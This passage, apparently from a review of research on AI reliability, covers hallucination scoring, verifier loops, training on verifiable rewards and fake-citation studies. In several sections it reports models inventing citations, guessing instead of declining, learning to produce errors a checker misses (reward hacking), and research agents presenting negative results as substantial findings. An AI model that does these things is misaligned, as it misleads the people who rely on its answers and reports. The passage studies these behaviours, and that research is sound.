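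Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

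One simple method for reducing hallucinations has a model answer a question twice, judge whether its two answers agree, and decline to answer if they don't. In a test on four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, this reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, because some of the discarded answers had been right. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to adopt it.

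Test designers have used penalties before, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty included in the question, because different uses call for different levels of caution, and a model that isn't told the penalty has no reliable way to match its caution to the use. A model told the penalty can give its best guess on a quiz question and decline to answer one about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues also suggest changing the popular tests in this way instead of adding more hallucination tests, which developers can easily ignore. Better models alone won't remove the problem because, they note, some questions have no answer that anyone could find, and scoring by accuracy rewards guesses on those too.

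Their argument, which is mainly about incentives, shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from those tests. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes release a more cautious model even when caution lowers its accuracy score. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model's confidence is roughly right. A model that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time will answer and lose a point per question on average. Training with the penalty would push its confidence toward its actual accuracy, while a single line of instructions in a prompt might not.

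The scoring also depends on who marks the answers. A model with no information except that 36% of findings in some field are false should decline to assert any one of them under the penalty of 9, since its expected score would be 0.64 − 0.36 × 9, or −2.6. But if the examiners took their answer key from the same journals, they would mark all 45 false findings as correct. The model would then earn a point for each false finding it repeated and lose 9 for each one it called wrong.

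## The view that checking and later training make output reliable

Some ways of checking a model's answers don't depend on what anyone has written, unlike an answer key copied from journals, which rewards the model for repeating the journals' mistakes. A computer can run a program to show whether it works, a proof checker can go through a proof line by line, and a laboratory can test a prediction. On a practical view of reliability, the language model then only has to propose answers, and most of them can be wrong as long as something else filters its output or corrects the model in later training.

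### Proposing and checking

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a language model writes a candidate plan and separate programs, called critics, check it. Some critics test hard requirements, such as whether each step is possible at that point in the plan. If a plan fails, the model gets feedback and writes another. The feedback ranges from a bare instruction to try again to a full list of faults. The loop returns a plan only when every critic that tests a hard requirement accepts it.

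One test was Blocks World, in which the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 alone found a correct plan for about 35% of 600 problems. With a plan-checking program called VAL in the loop, the success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of the problems, so GPT-4 must have failed repeatedly on some of them. The researchers also disguised the names of the blocks and actions, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 alone then solved one problem in 600, and with VAL in the loop it solved about 10%.

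Even in the disguised version, any plan the loop returned was correct according to VAL's rules. Kambhampati and colleagues call this property soundness, and it comes entirely from the critics. Completeness, which means finding a solution whenever one exists, depends on which plans the model can generate.

The critic also has to judge answers better than the model does. In the group's graph-colouring experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. It did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when it kept its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. They based that conclusion on models from 2024 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but the argument about soundness applies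 to any model that sometimes makes mistakes.

They consider two Google DeepMind systems related to their scheme. In FunSearch, a language model proposes solutions and a separate program scores them. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic evaluator for geometry.

### How good the check has to be

Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers, of which 10 are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The checker passes 9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of what passes is right. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in a million will almost certainly pass none of the 990 wrong answers, so nearly everything that passes is right.

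In general, if $\pi$ is the share of proposals that are right, $s$ the share of right ones that the checker accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table gives this share for several checkers, all of which accept 90% of right answers.

| Wrong answers accepted | 1 in 100,000 proposals right | 1 in 100 right | 30 in 100 right |
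|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 15% | 89% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 48% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A proof checker such as Lean belongs near the bottom row if the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Running code against tests can fall almost anywhere in the table, because a program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Retrieval, in which a program checks the answer against a source it looks up, works well for birthdays. But it would also mark the 45 false findings in the earlier example as correct, because journals published them.

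Laboratory tests can be weak filters. A single experiment with the same power and false-positive rate as in that example gives results close to those in the top row. If only 1 in 100 of a model's hypotheses is true, 14% of the positive results are correct. If all the positives are tested again, 72% of those that come up positive a second time are correct. Repetition helps here because the false positives occur by chance, independently in each experiment. Asking the same AI judge twice helps much less if it tends to make the same mistake both times.

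The quality of the proposals still matters, as the columns show. A check that accepts 5% of wrong proposals is nearly useless if 1 proposal in 100 is right, but quite good if 30 in 100 are. A better world model raises the share of proposals that are right, which makes cheap, imperfect checks more useful and reduces the number of proposals that someone has to pay to test.

### Training against a check

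Developers can also use checks to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem and a program tests the result, for example by comparing it with the known answer. The attempt receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of post-training models that reason at length. Unlike training on human ratings, this method doesn't require a person to judge each answer.

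The usual algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. If $R$ is an answer's reward, $\mu$ the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the answer gets an advantage of

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two answers in a group of eight are right, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

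If a fifth of the sentences about Australia's capital name Sydney, next-token training teaches the model to name Sydney a fifth of the time, while training with a verifiable reward reinforces only Canberra. Because the answers are checked during training, users who have no checker may still get a reliable answer if the skill carries over to their questions.

### Whether the training adds ability

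Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill was already in the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will almost always solve it at least once in 256.

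Pass@1 and pass@256 can therefore move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it might solve each of 70 problems in 60% of attempts and never solve the other 30. Pass@1 would rise from 2% to 42%, but pass@256 would fall from over 99% to 70%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Tests on coding and on problems with images gave similar results. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the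 training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell steadily.

The base models assigned fairly high probability to the answers that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct reasoning easier to draw out but added no fundamentally new reasoning, and that it narrowed the range of solvable problems. Six versions of the algorithm gave much the same result. Distillation, in which a model learns by next-token prediction from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggested that better exploration or more training might change it.

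One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. The paper compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on verifiable rewards, using another language model to judge each piece of reasoning several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. The difference was small on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

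Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They found at least one sound attempt for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, and sound reasoning for five of six such problems on the AIME. Their work was careful but covered very few problems. Wen and colleagues covered far more, using a judge that makes mistakes. That judge had learned from a model trained on verifiable rewards, so it might have rated reasoning in a familiar style more highly.

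Experiments with small models are easier to interpret because the researchers know exactly what data the base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained networks with 100 million weights on word problems that needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the networks further with verifiable rewards on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution only if every step was right. On problems of the original length, this further training improved pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that performance over many attempts got worse. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the reward training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on much harder problems didn't produce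 these gains.

Difficulty matters under this algorithm because if every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, more than 99.9% of groups of eight contain no right answer. The base model's ability therefore limits which problems the training can start with. Zhang and colleagues found a similar threshold for subject matter. When they moved the same arithmetic to a new setting, reward training transferred well if 1% of the base model's training data had come from that setting, but failed if the share was 0.1% or less.

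*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the best evidence that later training can produce new strategies. The study used an artificial language in which every step of a solution could be checked. A network first learned single steps, then was rewarded only for correct final answers. It began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, and solved problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts. The result also held for Qwen3-4B, a model trained on ordinary text, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After the training, 16 attempts produced valid short solutions that 1,024 attempts had rarely produced before.

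It is less clear how far a model can combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model individual ways of changing a string of letters. Reward training then taught it to apply these changes one after another, including in longer chains than it had practised, while next-token training on the same data did not. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result: reward training helped a model solve longer chains of algebra problems only if it had already seen two-part examples. In the mathematics tests of *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy after reward training stayed near zero in most cases that required a new strategy.

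On balance, training with verifiable rewards can build procedures that the base model almost never used, but only from parts the base model already has, and only on problems where some attempts succeed. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs, so leading companies may get further. How much the dispute matters in practice depends on who checks the output. Someone who reads a single answer benefits from a higher pass@1 whether or not training added new abilities. A mathematician can use a proof checker on thousands of attempts, and would be worse off if training narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

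### Learning to pass the check

Using a check in training can make that check less reliable as a filter. In the example with 10 right answers in 1,000, the checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers passes 9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about 85% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If training made all passing answers more common in the same proportion, until the model produced nothing else, every answer would pass the check and about 85% would be wrong. The false-acceptance rate measured before training would no longer apply, because the model would have learned to produce the kinds of error that the checker misses.

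Training on mathematics problems with known answers has a mild form of this fault, because the program checks the answer but not the reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO should on average favour correct reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But flawed reasoning is still rewarded when it reaches the right answer. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 20% of the time. About a third of the rewarded answers then rest on flawed reasoning.

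In a reproduction of a published training run, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of those right answers rested on flawed reasoning. This may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but readers of scientific work often rely on the reasoning when they apply a result to a new case. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. They could check the steps easily because they used artificial problems for which they had the true steps.

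### Claims with no cheap check

Many scientific claims can't be tested quickly or checked against a known answer. Finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks can take years, and no program can score whether a research question was worth asking. *SARL* (2026) calls training's dependence on automatic checks a "bottleneck of verifiability". Models can still learn from human ratings or AI judges in such areas, but these miss more errors, and training can teach a model to exploit their flaws.

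In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid. Their evidence on open-ended tasks comes from a study they carried out with a larger group, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The group gave the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI to research agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

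The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a repeat of the test on one paper, failed in nearly all the same ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers at a single date also can't show that the gap is growing. The group plans to repeat the test with newer models.

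Part of the difficulty may be that the tasks are open-ended, whether or not the results can be checked. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The results could be checked, because agents were scored on measured improvement in performance, but the best agents achieved only 15% of the human method's gains. Agents also produce papers that look finished but are not. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) found that 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check.

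Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and kept the same unpromising approach. In Kambhampati's terms, the loop had a critic that correctly rejected bad work, but the model didn't propose anything better.

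## How often current models get facts wrong, and whether they can tell

Answers to short factual questions are much easier to check than research papers, because the correct answers are already written down. The theorems of Mohsin and colleagues imply that every model gets some questions wrong, but only testing can show how many. The most useful tests count wrong answers separately from refusals, since a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

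The main current test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 3,000 open-ended questions once, without web search or other tools.

If a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right and a share $w$ wrong, its accuracy is $a$ and its hallucination rate is

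$$h = \frac{w}{1-a}$$

This is how often the model gave a wrong answer, out of all the questions it didn't get right. On the rest, it either declined or gave a partly correct answer. The net score is $100(a - w)$, so a model that declines every question scores zero.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is about 57%. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 called Carbon and Argon, so each gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions.

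Gemini 4's caution makes it less accurate. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can be at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can then be at most about 66%. On 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 would give about 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones, while Carbon would give at most 660 right and 40 wrong.

Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. With the 9-point penalty discussed earlier, Fable 5.2 would score −29 per 100 questions. Carbon would score higher than that if it answered more than about 5% of the questions correctly.

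A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions. The scores don't seem to depend much on whether models have seen the questions before. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the original version in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. By September 2026 the best score was 44. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement from 44 to Fable 5.2's 67 is larger than the 23-point difference.

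### Leading on accuracy and trailing on hallucination

Two earlier Anthropic models show how extra guessing can raise accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had yet measured, slightly above Claude Fable 5's. The table adds the share of wrong answers and the net score, both calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate.

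| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43.4 |

For every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones than Fable 5. If the two models differ only in how readily they answer, half of the additional answers were right, which is the break-even rate for the net score. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks above Fable 5 on accuracy but ties with it on net score. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would come out ahead, at −133 per 100 questions against −147.

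The hallucination rate exaggerates the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rate rose by 9 points, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by less than 2 points. This is partly because the rate goes up when a model learns the answers to questions it used to decline, since the same number of mistakes is then divided by a smaller number of questions that it got wrong or declined. If Fable 5.1 had made the same number of mistakes as Fable 5, its higher accuracy alone would have raised the rate from 63.6% to 67.1%.

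Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, because it answered more often when it was uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the test's original version, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44, one point more than Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy.

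Models with downloadable weights vary just as widely. A personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes June hallucination rates for two Chinese models, 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2. The blogger argues that bigger models trained on more facts learn to always have an answer. DeepSeek's model is about twice the size of GLM-5.2, but different companies made the two models and trained them differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. The post also gives Fable 5 a rate of 48%, well below the 63.6% reported in September, which suggests that these rates depend on the test settings.

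### What web search fixes

Models do much better on short questions when they can search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.1% with web search on SimpleQA, an older test of questions with a single undisputed answer, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3% of the test's items are thought to be faulty, so scores can hardly go any higher.

Fan and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test that is closer to how people use chatbots. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each answer, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, and the model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. An AI judge then looks up the sources, reading full papers where necessary. For programming,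 the judge instead checks for software packages and functions that don't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`.

A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 had a similar rate with web search. Search made it easier for models to find a real source, but they often attributed things to it that it doesn't contain. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

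In the same test, models hallucinated more in later turns of a conversation, apparently because they built on their own earlier errors. Reasoning before answering reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning didn't always reduce them further.

These rates count true statements attributed to the wrong paper as hallucinations, so a rate of 30% or 60% doesn't mean that that share of what the models wrote was false. The researchers also deliberately chose obscure material. The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims that two people had checked by hand, it agreed with them 97% of the time about whether the source was right, but only 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The models are now several generations old, so current ones may well do better. Still, the gap between 95% accuracy on SimpleQA and a 30% hallucination rate here is too large for the judge's errors to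 explain, so looking up a fact is evidently much easier than writing several paragraphs that stay faithful to their sources.

### An experiment on fake citations

The requirement to cite sources may have caused some of these errors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether models invent citations because training has rewarded answers that look well sourced. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal (here, an answer with citations) while doing worse on the goal itself (an answer with real citations). Naboulsi published the predictions and analysis plan before running any model.

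The experiment used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research, divided equally into three groups:

- *Known-real* questions call for a well-known work that a good model should remember.
- *Obscure-but-real* questions call for a work that exists but has been cited fewer than 50 times.
- *Unanswerable* questions call for a work that doesn't exist, so any citation has to be fake. Naboulsi searched four databases to make sure that nothing similar existed.

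A model can't correctly cite an obscure paper it never learned about, just as it can't cite one that doesn't exist. If missing knowledge were the only cause of fake citations, a model should behave much the same on questions about obscure papers and questions about nonexistent ones. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure but real papers, where the incentive to invent a citation is strongest.

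The models came from three open families, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family had a base model and versions saved after three successive stages of post-training. Every model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. This produced 43,200 answers, which Naboulsi checked using databases and an AI judge with web search.

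The main prediction, that fabrication would rise faster on obscure works than on well-known ones, failed. On the obscure-but-real questions, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fake citation rose from 5% for base models to 57% after all the post-training, but it rose about as steeply on the known-real questions. Per stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure works as on well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21, where 1 means no difference). After Naboulsi added three more models, the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

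The prediction about prompts held. The table shows the estimated chance of at least one fake citation in an answer.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9% | 1% |
| Post-trained | 34% | 74% |

Post-trained models fabricated citations about 45% of the time when the prompt asked only for a long answer, so length explains only part of the increase. The drop for base models is less certain because they rarely cite anything (one did so in 5% of its answers) and because a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations (72%, up from 48%).

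Part of the effect on post-trained models arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. If each citation had a 45% chance of being fake, an answer with two would contain at least one fake 70% of the time. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they were properly formatted. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it barely favoured either model. So a reward that counted citations would favour the post-trained models, but nobody has shown that their developers used such a reward.

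Most of the increase in fabrication had already appeared after instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, which involves no reward. This also counts against reward as the main explanation. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base model after this stage and 17 times after each of the later two. The models may have learned that a helpful answer includes references, and then followed instructions to provide them. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following alone could explain the results, and notes that proving the reward is responsible would require changing it during training.

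The exact percentages are uncertain. On 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking process was correct about 72% of the time, and 22% of the citations it marked as fake were real. Partway through the experiment, the judge began marking more citations as fake, for unknown reasons. The original plan was to accept every citation that the databases confirmed, but only 12 of 20 such citations passed a manual check, so Naboulsi had thousands of them judged again. Under the original plan, asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models by 25 percentage points instead of 40, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

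Fan and colleagues found that real sources are commonly cited for claims they don't contain. The judge never flagged such a case, so it probably missed some. The models also date from 2024 and have at most 72 billion weights, so their fabrication rates don't apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether models can tell

A model can decline the right questions only if it has some information about which answers it knows. As described earlier, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models giving short answers are well calibrated and post-trained models are not. This suggests that a model has this information after next-token training, and that post-training makes its answers reflect the information less accurately.

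Gemini 4's hallucination rate is indirect evidence that a post-trained model can still use such information. If Carbon got only a quarter of the questions right, it would have got 3% wrong, so about 90% of its answers marked right or wrong would have been right. A model that chose at random which questions to answer could match that only if it knew about 90% of the answers, which is more than Fable 5.2 knows. Unless Carbon's accuracy is very low, it must have some way of telling which questions it can answer.

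Researchers can also look for this information inside the network. As part of the citation study, Naboulsi trained a probe on the activations of Tülu 3 8B, a post-trained version of Llama, using 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge and science. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on new statements of the same kind, but only 0.43 at separating the model's real citations from its fake ones. Probes on other layers scored no higher than 0.53 on the citations.

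A second probe, trained on the model's own citations, scored 0.89 on citations from questions it hadn't seen. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes real citations from fake ones, but a probe for general truth doesn't detect it. Naboulsi cites an earlier study in which a probe trained to detect deliberately misleading answers similarly failed on answers that had become misleading as a side effect of training.

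The second probe might have learned only which questions were hard. To test this, Naboulsi trained another probe to estimate difficulty, measured by how often the base model offered any citation for a question. It scored only 0.52 at picking out fake citations, but the difficulty measure was crude, with just five levels. The citation probe also read the activations over the words of the citation itself, so it might have detected wording, such as unusually generic titles, rather than any record in the model of which papers exist.

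Naboulsi had planned to use a 70-billion-weight model, but it didn't fit the budget, so the experiment used a compressed version of an 8-billion-weight one. The training and test citations came from the same three fields, so the study doesn't show whether a probe trained on legal citations would work on medical ones. On this evidence, a developer who wanted to warn users about fake citations would have to train a probe on examples of them, and couldn't assume that it would also catch false dates or invented drug doses.

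### Missing knowledge and willingness to guess

The definition of the hallucination rate separates these two causes of error. Rearranged, it gives the share of all questions that a model gets wrong:

$$w = (1-a)\,h$$

A model's overall rate of wrong answers is the share of questions it doesn't get right multiplied by how often it gives a wrong answer to those questions. For Fable 5.2, this is 21% × 57%, or 12%.

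OpenAI's move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model can reduce its errors by guessing less when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the newer model's accuracy was 4 points higher, while its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. If the older model got 55% of the questions right (an assumed figure), it answered 92% of the remaining 45% incorrectly, or 41.4% of all questions. The newer model, with 59% right, got 20.9% wrong. If it had kept guessing at the old rate, it would have got 37.7% wrong. Knowing more therefore removed about 4 points of error, and guessing less removed about 17. If the older model's accuracy was below 55%, guessing less accounts for an even larger share of the reduction.

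The split is imperfect because the first factor includes questions that a cautious model could have answered correctly but declined, and the second includes confident false beliefs, which caution would not remove. Gemini 4's rate of 4% suggests that such beliefs cause few errors on this test, at least for that model. Naboulsi's experiment supports the same conclusion as OpenAI's results, because changing only the prompt doubled the rate at which post-trained models produced fake citations, even though their knowledge stayed the same.

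For short factual questions, missing knowledge limits how many answers a model can get right, but the number it gets wrong depends mostly on how readily it guesses, which developers can change. In longer answers with sources, a model with web search may also find the right paper and still misreport its contents, which neither learning more facts nor declining more questions would necessarily prevent. Readers have to open the source to catch such errors, and the two people who checked about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours.

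## Predicting the results of experiments not yet seen

No source gives the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so a model has to infer it from what it has learned about how things behave. Forecasting experiments is therefore the most direct test of whether next-token prediction teaches a model about the world as well as the writing about it. The test can mislead because a result may have leaked into the training data, perhaps through a draft that the researchers posted online. A model that has learned what researchers in a field tend to report can also guess many findings without understanding what causes them.

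### Choosing between two abstracts

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built BrainBench, the best-known early test, for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing every "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair, and the main test had 200 pairs.

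The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average training loss per token. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% when the researchers kept only the answers with the highest self-rated expertise. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones, and base models did slightly better than chat versions of the same models.

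One check for leakage compared each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict is probably one it has memorised. The BrainBench abstracts showed no sign of this, but neither did scientific articles that were in some models' training data, so the check can't rule out that a model had read an abstract once. A stronger check was to train a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and this model still beat the experts.

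The models had evidently learned something general, but what they learned is less clear. Their accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the sentences with the altered results, so they must have used the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned patterns that underlie neuroscience. But scientists write abstracts after they know the result, and the opening sentences often lead up to it. A model could exploit that without having learned much neuroscience. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excel at BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. This doesn't settle whether the patterns they learned were in neuroscience or in how abstracts are written.

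If the models merely reproduced the field's expectations, the abstracts that were hard for the experts should also have been hard for the models. The correlation in difficulty between models and experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. However, the experts gave 1,011 answers, or about five per abstract, and the noise in such small samples could have made the measured correlation much lower than the true one.

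BrainBench is also a poor test of whether a model can predict null results, where a treatment makes no difference. GPT-4 wrote 100 additional pairs, and its instructions listed altering a non-significant finding as a common mistake. Journals also leave out many null results. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, a forecaster who always predicted a positive result would be right about all 125 published studies but wrong about 875 of the 1,000 studies that scientists carried out.

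### Predicting the size of an effect

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than choosing the likelier of two results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this task in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, using 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, different groups saw different messages and then answered the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate each group's answers and used the difference between groups as its forecast. Across 476 effects, the forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real results, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

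These experiments were preregistered, meaning that the original researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Some were unpublished, so GPT-4 couldn't have read their results. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but similar to those of expert forecasters.

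The forecasts also systematically overestimated the effects, an error that correlation doesn't measure. If every forecast were twice the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, but a researcher who relied on the forecasts to choose a sample size would recruit too few people. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 390 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detection. A researcher who expected 0.4 would recruit 98 per group and have only a 29% chance of detecting the real effect.

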